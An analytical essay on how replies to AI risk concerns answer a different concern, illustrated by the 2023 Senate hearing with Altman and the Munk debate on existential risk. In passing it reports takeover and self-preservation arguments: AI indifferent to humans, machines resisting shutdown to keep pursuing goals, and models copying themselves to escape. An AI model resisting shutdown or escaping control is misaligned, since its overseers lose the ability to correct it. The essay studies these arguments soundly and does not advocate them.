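# When Replies to AI Risk Concerns Answer a Different Concern

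## What a reply must do to answer a concern

In arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a concern is a claim that a particular harm could come about in a particular way. Some replies are mismatches, meaning that they could be entirely true without weakening the concern.

Suppose a resident says at a town meeting that criminals could use a company's new AI model to break into the local hospital's computers. The company's spokesperson replies that the hospital's nurses now use the model to finish their paperwork in two thirds of the time. That may be true, and good for the nurses, but it doesn't make the computers any harder to break into.

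### Ignorance of refutation

Aristotle named this mistake in *On Sophistical Refutations*, a treatise on arguments that look like disproofs but are not. He called it ignorance of refutation, and later writers adopted the Latin version, *ignoratio elenchi*. He had in mind a contest in which one player defended a thesis while the other asked questions and tried to use the answers to prove the thesis's contradictory, the statement that must be true if the thesis is false and false if the thesis is true. Proving a related statement did not count. The questioner also had to contradict the thesis "in the same respect and relation and manner and time" as the first player had asserted it.

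Aristotle points out that two is double one but not double three, so a questioner who concludes that two both is and is not double has not refuted anyone. He also notes that one thing can be twice as long as another without being twice as broad, or be double at one time and not at another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives a modern example, in which a sound argument that Calgary is not the biggest city in Canada does not refute the claim that it is the fastest growing. The condition about time matters a good deal for AI. A speaker who shows that no AI system can escape its operators today has not contradicted someone who fears that one will in ten years.

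Aristotle thought every fallacy involved some breach of this definition. Because this idea was broad, textbook writers put so many different faults under "failure of relevance" that Charles Hamblin called the category a "rag-bag" in his 1970 book *Fallacies*. In the narrower sense that many textbooks treat as central, the fault is proving something other than the point at issue.

The standard also needs to be looser for public argument. People who argue about AI rarely prove anything outright, and a reply can be useful by showing that a harm is less likely without ruling it out. The Fallacy Files page *Red Herring* has a more suitable condition, under which premises are irrelevant to a conclusion if their truth does not make the conclusion more likely. By that condition, a reply bears on a concern if its truth would make the feared harm less likely.

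### Relevance depends on the discussion

The philosopher Douglas Walton held that to judge whether an argument is relevant, one has to know which discussion it belongs to and what that discussion is for. He and the logician Erik Krabbe sorted discussions into six types, and *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) sets out these types and their goals. People try to persuade each other about a disputed claim, negotiate a deal, inquire into an open question, deliberate about what to do, seek information, or quarrel.

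The same words can be relevant in one type of dialogue and irrelevant in another. Macagno (2008), in *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory*, gives the example of threats, which have a place in negotiation, where the parties want a settlement, but not in an attempt to establish that a claim is true. Moving from one type to another is not wrong in itself. People who are deciding whether to build a nuclear reactor may stop to ask experts whether reactors are safe, which helps them decide. The move becomes a problem when one party shifts to a discussion that serves only its own purposes.

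Walton's *Dialectical Relevance in Persuasion Dialogue* offers a procedure for judging whether an argument is relevant in an attempt at persuasion. The analyst works forward from the argument to see what it could help to prove, and backward from the thesis to see what a person would need to show. If the two lines of reasoning meet, the argument is relevant. Walton tries this on an example from the logician Irving Copi, in which legislators support a housing bill by arguing only that decent housing for everyone is desirable. Hardly anybody disagrees with that, and the speeches don't address the open question, which is whether this bill would provide such housing and do so better than any practical alternative.

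The speeches sound relevant because they share a topic with the bill. *Profiles of Dialogue for Relevance* (Walton and Macagno, 2016) distinguishes sharing a topic from bearing on a claim, and one of its examples contains both. The novelist Arthur Hailey had called the Canadian city of Windsor grimy. Senator Paul Martin answered that Windsor had one of the best flower parks in the country, fine schools, and hard-working and tolerant people. The park is some evidence against Hailey's claim. The schools and the people share its topic but don't bear on it, because a grimy city could have both. Likewise, the spokesperson's remark about the nurses has only the hospital and the model in common with the resident's concern.

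### Straw man, red herring and change of subject

People who notice a mismatch usually make one of a few accusations, each of which needs different evidence. One is that the reply attacks a straw man, a distorted version of the opponent's position. Walton, in *The straw man fallacy*, adopts an existing definition with three conditions: the speaker attributes a position to the opponent, the opponent in fact holds a different one, and the speaker criticises the first as though the opponent held it. In Walton's example, Bob holds a moderate "green" position on industrial pollution, and Arlene tells him that he is committed to abolishing private property and all manufacturing.

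Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, distinguish misrepresenting a position from picking out a weak version of it (the weak man) and from attacking a position that nobody holds (the hollow man). When a debate has more than two sides, a fair attack on one party's view can look like a distortion of another's (a collateral straw man).

A red herring leads the audience to a different issue, usually a livelier one. In one textbook example, a speaker responds to environmentalists' warnings about nuclear power by saying that electricity is dangerous wherever it comes from and that careless people electrocute themselves every year. Walton, in *Classification of Fallacies of Relevance*, wanted to keep the label for cases with evidence that the speaker meant to divert the listener. He said that someone who merely proves the wrong thing has taken "a bad shot". He also found that several of the textbooks'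 examples could fit either category. A transcript seldom shows what a speaker intended, which is a good reason to prefer the word "mismatch", since it doesn't accuse the speaker of trickery.

A person can change the subject without pretending to refute anything. In an example Walton and Macagno borrow from linguistics, one person remarks that Mrs Jenkins is an old windbag, and the other replies that the weather is lovely for March. The second speaker may have a decent reason, such as Mrs Jenkins standing behind them. Lander University's course notes, *Ignoratio Elenchi*, list changing the subject alongside the red herring and add that lawyers can call such an answer "nonresponsive". Answering a different question from the one asked is a dodge, whether or not it is intentional, and experiments suggest that listeners often fail to notice.

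### Five concerns

"AI risk" covers several claims that have little in common beyond the technology. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the scientific evidence, sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. A slightly finer division, by who acts and how the harm happens, makes an argument easier to follow.

| Concern | Who acts | How the harm comes about | What would prevent it |
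|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People with harmful aims | They use an AI system as a tool, for example for fraud or a cyberattack | Denying them the help, catching them, or hardening their targets |
| Loss of control | AI systems | They act in ways that people did not intend and cannot stop or correct | Systems that reliably accept correction, means of shutdown that work, or not building the systems |
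| Concentration of power | A few people, companies or states | AI gives them dominance over everyone else | Legal and political checks on whoever controls the systems |
| Present harms | Organisations and individuals who rely on AI now | A system makes a biased decision or gives false information, and someone acts on it | Testing, correction, a right of appeal, or leaving that decision to people |
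| Job loss | Employers | They give AI work that they used to pay people to do | Slower adoption or new kinds of work; income support would soften the harm |

According to ASIS International's summary of the safety report, misuse requires someone who intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm or commit crimes. Loss of control can happen without such a person. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes how it could happen if systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

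Because the actors differ, a remedy for one concern may do nothing for another, or make it worse. An AI system that always obeyed its user and stopped immediately when told to would largely answer the concern about loss of control. But it would also be very useful to a criminal or a would-be dictator, because it would obey them too.

Concentration of power is the concern that people most easily treat as part of another. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on AI risks in January 2026, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes two of the essay's headings, "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power", which class both as misuse. The two are worth separating because the people who seize power may be the system's lawful owners, and a measure that keeps outsiders away from the system does not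 constrain its owners.

The label "present harms" describes when a harm occurs more than how it comes about, so it overlaps with the other categories. *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary of the safety report by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists cyberattacks, which are a form of misuse, among the harms for which evidence is growing. Job loss may have begun as well. The report found no overall effect on employment by early 2026, but The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard* quotes it on signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

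One person can hold several of these concerns at once. Quartz counts five groups of risks in Amodei's essay, including autonomy, misuse by individuals, misuse by states and economic disruption. Even a good reply about jobs would leave most of the essay unanswered.

### A test in four steps

Ancient teachers of rhetoric taught students to find the exact point in dispute before arguing. Walton and Macagno repeat the standard example of a trial for theft. The defendant may deny taking the thing, say it was his own, or admit the theft and argue that he was right to take a weapon away from a lunatic. Each defence answers a specific part of the charge. One can break down a concern about AI in the same way and check a reply against it in four steps.

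1. State the concern as a chain of premises, all of which have to hold for the harm to come about.
2. Grant, for the sake of argument, that the reply is true.
3. Ask which premise becomes less likely once the reply is true.
4. If none does, look for a linking premise, a further and often unstated claim that would make the reply bear on the chain, and ask whether the speaker holds it.

The resident's chain of premises might be: some criminals want to break into the hospital's computers, they can get hold of the model, the model gives them help they could not easily find elsewhere, and that help makes them succeed more often. Even if the nurses finish their paperwork sooner, every premise is as likely as before. A further premise could link the two, such as that the hospital has used the hours saved to guard its computers. The reply addresses a different concern unless the spokesperson had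 said this earlier in the evening, in which case it would bear on the last premise.

Assuming a reply is true lets us judge its relevance separately from its truth. For example, "No criminal can get hold of the model" directly contradicts the second premise. If the model is in fact on every phone in town, the reply is false but still relevant.

Lander University suggests a quick check in the other direction, by supposing the premises are false and asking whether the conclusion would then be false too. This is too strict for the third step, because it would rule out relevant evidence. A suspect's fingerprint on the window is evidence of guilt, even though the suspect could be guilty without having left one.

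The fourth step needs the most care, because a sufficiently generous analyst can rescue anything. One only has to add the premise "if this reply is true, the concern is false", and the nurses' paperwork refutes the resident after all. Hence the question whether the speaker holds the linking premise, on the evidence of what that speaker has said elsewhere. (Walton and Macagno fill gaps in an argument with premises that the audience accepts. They want to know whether an argument can reach its conclusion for those listeners. To judge whether a speaker missed the point, the speaker's own beliefs matter more.)

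The reply that today's AI systems can't escape human control doesn't directly refute any premise of the worry that future systems will. But the speaker may also believe that progress will be slow enough for people to see the danger coming and respond. That premise makes the reply relevant. The disagreement is then about the speed of progress, and the speaker could well be wrong about that while still addressing the concern.

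### Replies to the danger and replies to the remedy

Many concerns come with a proposal. The resident may claim both that the model makes a break-in more likely and that the company should withdraw it. The nurses' paperwork bears on the second claim. Losing that benefit to the town is a good reason against withdrawal, but it gives no reason to think the computers are safe.

Walton gives an example of this kind of shift. A friend says that one brand of coffee tastes better than another, and someone objects that the maker of the first brand also sold a baby formula that contributed to thousands of deaths. That may be a reason not to buy the coffee, but it has no bearing on how the coffee tastes. The objection changes the discussion from whether a claim is true to what to do.

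A reply about an action's drawbacks, benefits or side effects is appropriate when the question is what to do. It becomes a mismatch when the speaker uses it to draw a conclusion about the danger, as in "withdrawing the model would hurt the nurses, so people should stop worrying about hackers".

People who warn of risks can make the same mistake when they reply to objections. Suppose someone asks the resident whether withdrawing the model would work, given that criminals could switch to another company's, and the resident answers that patients could die as a result of a break-in. As in Copi's housing debate, the answer explains why a solution matters without showing that this proposal would be one.

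### An example with numbers

Invented figures make it easier to see what a reply changes. Suppose that in any year someone attempts to break into the hospital's computers with probability 0.2. Without help from AI an attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, and with it the figure is 0.05. The yearly risk is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds:

- without AI help, 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or one year in 500;
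- with AI help, 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one year in 100.

The resident's concern is the difference, 0.008 a year.

The reply "The model has no goals of its own" changes none of these numbers, because the criminal supplies the goal. To answer the concern, the reply would need a linking premise such as "a tool without goals cannot add to the harm its user does." That premise would also apply to crowbars and explosives, and few people would accept it once they heard it stated. If the resident had instead feared that the model would attack the hospital unprompted, the reply would be relevant, because having no goals would make the model much less likely to do that.

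If the reply "A search engine gives the same help" is true, the model does not increase the risk. The yearly risk then depends on what the 0.01 meant. If it already describes a criminal with a search engine, the model adds nothing, the 0.05 is a mistake, and the yearly risk stays at 0.002. If it describes a criminal with no such help, then anyone with a search engine already succeeds with probability 0.05, and the yearly risk is 0.01 with or without the model. In that case the hospital should be alarmed, even though the company's model does not add to the risk.

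The reply can also be partly true. If a search engine raises the chance of success to 0.03, the model adds 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 0.004 a year, half of what the resident feared.

A reply about safeguards can be assessed with the same figures. If the company's filters withhold the model's help in nine attempts out of ten, the average chance of success is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014, and the yearly risk is 0.0028. One may doubt that filters work that well, but the reply still addresses the concern.

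The nurses' time matters when deciding on a remedy, but it isn't part of calculating the added risk. If a successful break-in would cost the hospital $50 million, the added risk costs it an average of 0.008 × $50 million, or $400,000, a year, and the nurses' time might easily be worth more. The spokesperson could have accepted the concern and disputed the remedy by saying that the risk does go up but the model is worth it.

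### Where the test can go wrong

The first step requires a chain to write down, and concerns often barely contain one. "AI could go terribly wrong" specifies no actor and no route to harm. Almost any reply will answer some version of it and miss others, so a mismatch may be as much the fault of the person who raised the concern as of the person who replied.

Even when a speaker has said more, the analyst can misread it. An analyst who writes down the wrong premises has built a straw man and may then wrongly fault a reply for not addressing it. Aikin and Casey point out that detecting a straw man requires knowing the correct representation of the position. Walton regards the speaker's exact words, in context, as the best evidence of that position. Even with a transcript, the work is laborious. In *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, Walton and Macagno need nine steps to decide whether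 someone has committed a straw man.

A reply is harder to get right when it addresses a group rather than one person. Walton quotes the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan, who warned against taking one premise from some members of a party and another from other members, then attributing the conclusion to all of them, when perhaps every member would reject it. Both the people who worry about AI and the people who dismiss that worry are parties of this kind.

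A reply can seem irrelevant because the speaker hasn't yet had time to show how it bears on the concern. A lawyer whose questions seem irrelevant can ask the judge for some latitude to show where they lead, and Walton notes that the same problem comes up in the middle of any debate. A panellist with ninety seconds may have had a premise linking the reply to the concern but no time to state it.

The two sides may also disagree about what the question is. *Relevance*, an entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, gives the case of a student who asks for three more points because he will otherwise fail the exam. The plea is irrelevant because the question is what grade the work deserves, and the teacher decides what the question is. Often nobody has that authority. A speaker accused of missing the point can answer that the other side has asked the wrong question, and sometimes that is true.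 In a hearing, a committee chair can rule on the matter, but a podcast or an open letter has no chair, so the two sides end up arguing about the question as well.

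## A Senate question about extinction answered as a question about jobs

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, changed a question put to a witness while chairing a US Senate hearing on AI on 16 May 2023. The hearing was the first in a series planned by a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee. Three witnesses testified under oath: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience known for his criticism of present-day AI. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

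### The exchange

In his opening statement, Blumenthal listed harms that people had already seen, including housing discrimination and voice cloning, and then said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would put millions out of work.

He first asked about accuracy labels for AI models, then returned to jobs. He reminded Altman of his statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare in the long term. Then he asked Altman "what your biggest nightmare is and whether you share that concern".

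Altman talked about jobs for more than 300 words. He said the effect on them would be significant but hard to predict. He called GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time, "a tool, not a creature", and said people had a great deal of control over how they used it. He said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He expected it to automate some jobs entirely and create better ones, and he thought governments would have to do most of the work of easing the change. He finished by saying he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future. He did not mention the sentence Blumenthal had quoted or name a nightmare.

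Blumenthal asked the other two witnesses for their reactions to "those questions". Montgomery began with "On the jobs point" and discussed only jobs. She said that new jobs would appear, many more would change and some would disappear, and that IBM had pledged to train 30 million people by 2030.

Marcus first returned to the labels, then disagreed with Altman about jobs. He said new technologies had always brought new professions, but this one would be different. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at every kind of task, to replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years. Though unsure he was allowed to say it, he also told Blumenthal, "Sam's worst fear I do not think is employment." Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and Marcus thought it "germane to find out".

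Blumenthal invited Altman to respond if he cared to. After a few more words on jobs, Altman said his worst fear was that the field and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in "a lot of different ways" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him and praised OpenAI and IBM for coming, and then the next senator took over.

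### What Altman had written

The sentence Blumenthal read out opens *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post Altman wrote in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI. The post doesn't mention jobs. Altman thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen, but he singled out machine intelligence because it could destroy every human being. He thought it could do this without being evil. More probably, it would not care about people either way and would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to people washing their hands, which kills bacteria without any ill will towards them.

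In the terms of the previous section, this is a concern about loss of control, and Altman said enough for a reader to write it down as a chain:

1. Someone builds a machine more intelligent than people.
2. It pursues a goal that would be easier to reach with people's resources, or without people.
3. It does not care about people enough to leave them alone.
4. People fail to stop it in time.

He was unsure about the date, and found it hard to say whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred.

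Blumenthal's guess was wrong about Altman's post and probably also wrong about what Altman believed at the time of the hearing. The post was eight years old by then, and Altman could have changed his mind. But The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks AI will bring lots of great new jobs* reports that he had called human extinction the worst case in an interview earlier in 2023.

Blumenthal misread Altman, but he did not set up a straw man. He said "may have", and he did not attack the view he attributed to Altman, because he held it himself. Still, the reading is strained. Unemployment threatens people's livelihoods. Treating it as a threat to humanity's existence requires a further premise, such as that mass unemployment would cause a collapse that nobody survived, and neither man suggested one.

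### Testing the replies

Altman was optimistic about jobs because he thought earlier technologies had led to better work and GPT-4 does tasks rather than jobs. Even if both are true, they don't change how likely any of the four premises is.

Altman's prediction of great jobs in the future, if it covers the long run, implies that humanity survives, because there must be people to do those jobs. But he assumed survival without arguing for it, so his prediction doesn't address the worry about extinction.

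The remark that GPT-4 is "a tool, not a creature" comes closer to addressing Altman's 2015 concern, because if people control GPT-4, it is not going to wipe them out. But the remark applies to the superhuman machine he had in mind then only if later systems will be as easy to control, and he evidently did not take that for granted. Later in the hearing, he told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted a licensing scheme because of where the technology was heading, not because of what current models could do.

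Montgomery's answer has no more bearing on extinction than Altman's. But she had not written the sentence in question, and she announced which point she was taking up, so an attentive listener could tell that another was still open. As a reply to the worry about jobs, it was relevant, since retraining would soften the harm. (Senator Josh Hawley later brought up an announcement by IBM that, as he described it, could mean 7,800 lay-offs because of AI.)

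Marcus replied directly to Altman on jobs by denying that the past is a guide this time, which removes the main support for Altman's optimism. In his separate remark about the worst fear, he was objecting to the way the discussion was going, not trying to put his own worry on the record. Later that week he told TechCrunch that current AI was a threat to democracy and was "not going to annihilate all humans".

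When Altman tried again, he did answer the question about his fears, but too vaguely for anyone to carry out the first step of the test. He held the whole industry responsible and said the harm could come about in many ways, which fits all five concerns in the previous section, including job loss. Listeners could fill in the missing part themselves, and they did so differently. The TechCrunch interviewer noticed that Altman still hadn't mentioned autonomous weapons, which he had discussed as a top concern some years before. *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight* noted that he hadn't mentioned existential risk.

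### Half of a double question

There is a reasonable defence of Altman's talk about jobs. Blumenthal had asked two things, including whether Altman shared his concern about employment, and Altman answered that part properly by saying that there would be losses but that he was hopeful. Blumenthal had also introduced the whole question as one about "the jobs issue" and suggested that the quotation referred to jobs. Altman may have followed the chair's lead only out of politeness, or may not have noticed that extinction had been left out.

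This defence explains well where the substitution came from, but not as well why Altman let it stand, since he knew better than anyone else in the room what he had meant in 2015. He could have said in one sentence that he had been writing about extinction and also had views on jobs. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a set of notes by someone who live-tweeted the hearing, has a bracketed remark in place of his reply, noting that he didn't make the correction. Each senator had only seven minutes, but nobody cut Altman off. The defence also doesn't cover his second attempt, because by then Marcus had said plainly that the fear was not about employment, so the question about extinction was no longer mixed with one about jobs.

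Altman's answer about jobs avoided the subject of extinction, but whether he did so on purpose is harder to say. Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* described the answer as possibly "an attempt to dodge". Marcus vouched for Altman at the hearing, saying that from the next chair his sincerity about his fears was physically apparent. Two years later, in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) had decided that he probably shouldn't have believed him. But he changed his mind mainly because Altman later opposed regulation, which is little evidence of why Altman talked about jobs that morning.

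The two answers led to different news coverage. Capelouto's (2023) Semafor report, last updated an hour before the hearing ended, led with Altman's statement that AI would automate some jobs away. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) put "go quite wrong" in its headline.

### Extinction under another heading

The subject came up again that day when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, intentionally or not, use AI "to kill all of us". He asked each of them for two or three rules in response, in plain English. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and a set of safety tests, including one to check whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

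The danger in Altman's example comes from the model rather than from people, as it does in Kennedy's scenario. The example still bears on part of that scenario, because Kennedy had allowed for accidents, and careless developers might build something they can't control. A rule based on it would do less against developers who meant to kill. Oddly, Altman failed to describe a particular route to disaster when one senator asked what he feared, but described one later when another asked him for rules.

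Hawley read out a list of harms: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He did not include extinction, which was fair because he had said he was listing the risks of generative AI "even in its current form".

Towards the end of the hearing, Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it appropriate that they had spent most of the time on current risks, but he also wanted time for the challenges of more capable systems, which might be "not super far" away. Blumenthal agreed that the danger from such systems could be closer than many people appreciated, but he did not return to the quotation.

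### The later hearings

Blumenthal separated the two dangers ten weeks later, at a hearing on 25 July 2023. In the hearing record, which has the same main title as the earlier one, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he speaks of possible human extinction, an AI system that resists being switched off, and "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios". He then says that the dangers are "not just extinction but loss of jobs". He still counted job loss among his worst nightmares, but he no longer interpreted someone else's nightmare as job loss.

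The record suggests that the change came from the new witnesses' testimony rather than from Marcus's intervention. Blumenthal said that written testimony from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had reinforced such fears. Amodei sorted the risks for the senators into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term misuse of AI for science and engineering, and the long-term question of whether truly autonomous models might threaten humanity. Because Amodei had separated the concerns, Blumenthal did not have to guess which one a witness meant.

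Blumenthal's office still gave jobs more prominence than extinction. Its press release, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, summarised his warnings as diseases and other biological threats, interference with nuclear weapons, and the loss of jobs. The word "extinction" appears only in the transcript underneath. Hawley raised yet another concern at the July hearing, saying that the "true nightmare" was a transfer of power from the people to one, two or three corporations in control of AI.

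At a hearing on 17 September 2024, Blumenthal recalled Altman's testimony, saying that Altman "shared his worst fear that AI could cause significant harm to the world" (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). This is close to what Altman finally said, but it leaves out his answer about jobs and the prompting from Marcus, so Altman seems to have volunteered the fear. It also attributes the harm only to the technology, whereas Altman had said "we, the field, the technology, the industry".

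The witnesses that day were more specific. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said many people inside the leading companies believed that AI at least as smart as humans could, at worst, lead to "literal human extinction". William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, said AI could cause a catastrophe by carrying out cyberattacks autonomously or by helping to create new biological weapons.

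Altman next testified in Congress in May 2025, at a hearing that Fortune (2025) reported was focused on winning the AI race against China. A week later, Marcus wrote about the contrast between the two appearances. He also quoted the line about "significant harm to the world", although he was the one who had asked for something more specific.

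## A debate on existential threat that turned to timelines and policy

On 22 June 2023, five weeks after Altman's testimony, four scientists debated human extinction in Toronto at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the resolution as "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat," which is clearly not a question about jobs.

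Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development. Mitchell studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute.

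The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, introduced the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording, the definition covers both premature extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. This made the meaning of "existential" clear enough, but the speakers still used "threat" in different senses.

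### The vote

Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a three-minute rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. In a vote at the start, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds.

Karl von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) that the voting system broke down during the second vote. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, called the result a draw for the time being, and promised ticket holders a ballot by email. Von Wendt, who agrees with the resolution, counted the hands visible behind the stage and got almost a tie. The organisers first posted 61% for the resolution, then corrected this to 64%, and declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners on a three-point swing.

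This is weak evidence that either side won. Von Wendt didn't know how many people had returned the ballot, and those who did may have differed from the audience in the hall. Even a perfect count would show only the net change. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the same 3-point swing would have resulted if 13 people in every 100 had stopped supporting the resolution and 10 had started.

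### Four arguments

Griffiths interviewed all four speakers shortly before the debate, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts. Tegmark described three ways in which AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that didn't match human goals, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might obtain a superintelligent system that obeyed its owner. Or companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that didn't, until people were neither in control nor needed. The first is a loss of control in the usual sense, and the second is misuse. In the third, people give up control voluntarily and gradually.

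Bengio thought that once many people had access to AI smarter than they were, someone would almost certainly give it instructions that led to a catastrophe, maliciously or by mistake. He also argued that nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, because it has to survive to achieve the goal. To survive, it may try to control its surroundings, including the people in them.

LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem". He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone had invented it was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation, and make them smarter in stages. He argued that the systems would not want to dominate, because that drive comes from evolution in social species and not from intelligence. Orangutans, for example, are intelligent but don't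 have it. He also argued that criminals with powerful AI would face far more numerous and better-funded opponents with even more powerful AI.

Mitchell said that current systems were tools without desires. On stage she argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand that a request to fix climate change was not a request to kill everyone. She found only misuse plausible, but said that terrorists could already look up how to make weapons, and she thought society had enough layers of protection to survive an attack.

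Several of these replies directly address the concern. If LeCun is right about orangutans, a powerful system is less likely to seek control. Mitchell's point about climate change, if true, makes a disastrous misunderstanding less likely. A reader of von Wendt's article replied that such a machine might know exactly what people wanted and not care. This disagreement is about the danger itself, and the two sides could have debated it all evening.

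### Byrnes's list

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought that they had often talked past each other instead, and listed five ways:

1. LeCun took future safety work into account when judging the threat, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to recognise the threat so that the work would get done.
2. Speakers moved to the question of when dangerous AI might arrive, or whether large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, would lead to it.
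3. Along with their arguments, they conveyed a general feeling for or against AI.
4. They moved to what governments should do.
5. They moved to which problems deserve attention first, as when Mitchell said that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

Byrnes favours the resolution and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10%. That is a reason to check the list for bias, though Byrnes's main complaint about timelines was with the resolution's supporters, particularly Bengio.

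The third item is hard to test because it concerns tone. LeCun said scenarios of AI wiping out the Earth sounded like film plots. Tegmark, in his interview, compared people who dismissed the risk to characters in the film *Don't Look Up*, in which much of the public ignores an approaching comet. Neither comparison is evidence about how likely extinction is. But LeCun went on to say that people would build AI gradually, and Tegmark said nobody understood how the systems worked. Both claims are relevant to how dangerous AI is.

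### A city's fires and its fire department

Byrnes explained the first item by comparing AI to fire in a city. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 100 buildings catch fire each year. Without precautions, one fire in ten would spread and destroy a district, so the city would lose ten districts a year. Building codes and fire crews reduce that to one fire in 10,000, or one district a century.

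A resident and a fire chief who agree on every figure can still reasonably disagree about whether fire is a very serious threat to the city or no great threat. The resident means the risk that remains after the precautions everyone expects, while the chief means the risk there would be without them.

If LeCun is right that engineers will make AI safe, extinction is unlikely, and his reply answers the resolution in the resident's sense. But just as good fire crews don't show that fires would go out by themselves, his reply doesn't address the chief's sense, which concerns what would happen without the engineers' work.

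Bengio's response has the opposite limitation. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short forum post, quotes him telling LeCun that proposing solutions to the safety problem "means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". That is a fair point in the chief's sense, but it doesn't hold in the resident's sense, because having a fire department doesn't show that the city is likely to burn.

Byrnes didn't think this confusion had done much damage. That seems right, because the speakers would still have disagreed if they had all used the resident's sense. LeCun expected people to take the precautions. He told Griffiths that people would give up on human-level AI if they found no way to make it safe, just as engineers had dropped the idea of nuclear-powered cars as too dangerous. Tegmark thought the precautions were already failing. Companies under commercial pressure had connected powerful systems to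 the internet and taught them to write code, despite years of warnings from researchers against doing either.

The comparison with fire is also rather generous to LeCun, because a fire department has a record that anyone can check. LeCun was counting on a possible solution he said he had thought of, but he admitted that nobody had built it and that he couldn't yet tell whether it worked.

LeCun's argument also required the precautions to be extremely reliable. By von Wendt's account, he compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. To reduce the risk to that level, the precautions could fail only once in 20 million times if the danger without them were one in five, or once in 100,000 times if it were one in 1,000. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about a design before building it. LeCun's answer addresses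 the resolution in the resident's sense, but he hadn't shown that it was true.

Byrnes's list of ambiguities in "threat" leaves out how large a risk has to be to count as one. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". Both can be true. If any risk above zero is a threat, then the asteroid is one too, and the supporters win almost automatically. Tegmark's own view was much stronger. Von Wendt understood him to put the risk above 10%, which contradicts LeCun's "negligible". Arguing only for a nonzero risk made the resolution easier for Tegmark to defend, but it also obscured how much he and LeCun disagreed.

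### When it might arrive

The resolution contains no date. Byrnes observed that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. Bengio had similarly told Griffiths that he would worry "whether it's three years or 30 years". Speakers on both sides still discussed timelines. Bengio discussed whether scientists would soon find what current systems lacked. Tegmark, in his rebuttal, asked his opponents how likely superhuman intelligence was to emerge. Mitchell called the extinction scenarios unrealistic for the foreseeable future.

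The speakers split differently on timing than on the resolution. According to von Wendt's table of their positions, Bengio thought superhuman AI could come in five to 20 years. Tegmark and LeCun also thought it possible in the foreseeable future, and only Mitchell did not. So even if Bengio had proved his timeline, LeCun would have had no reason to change his vote.

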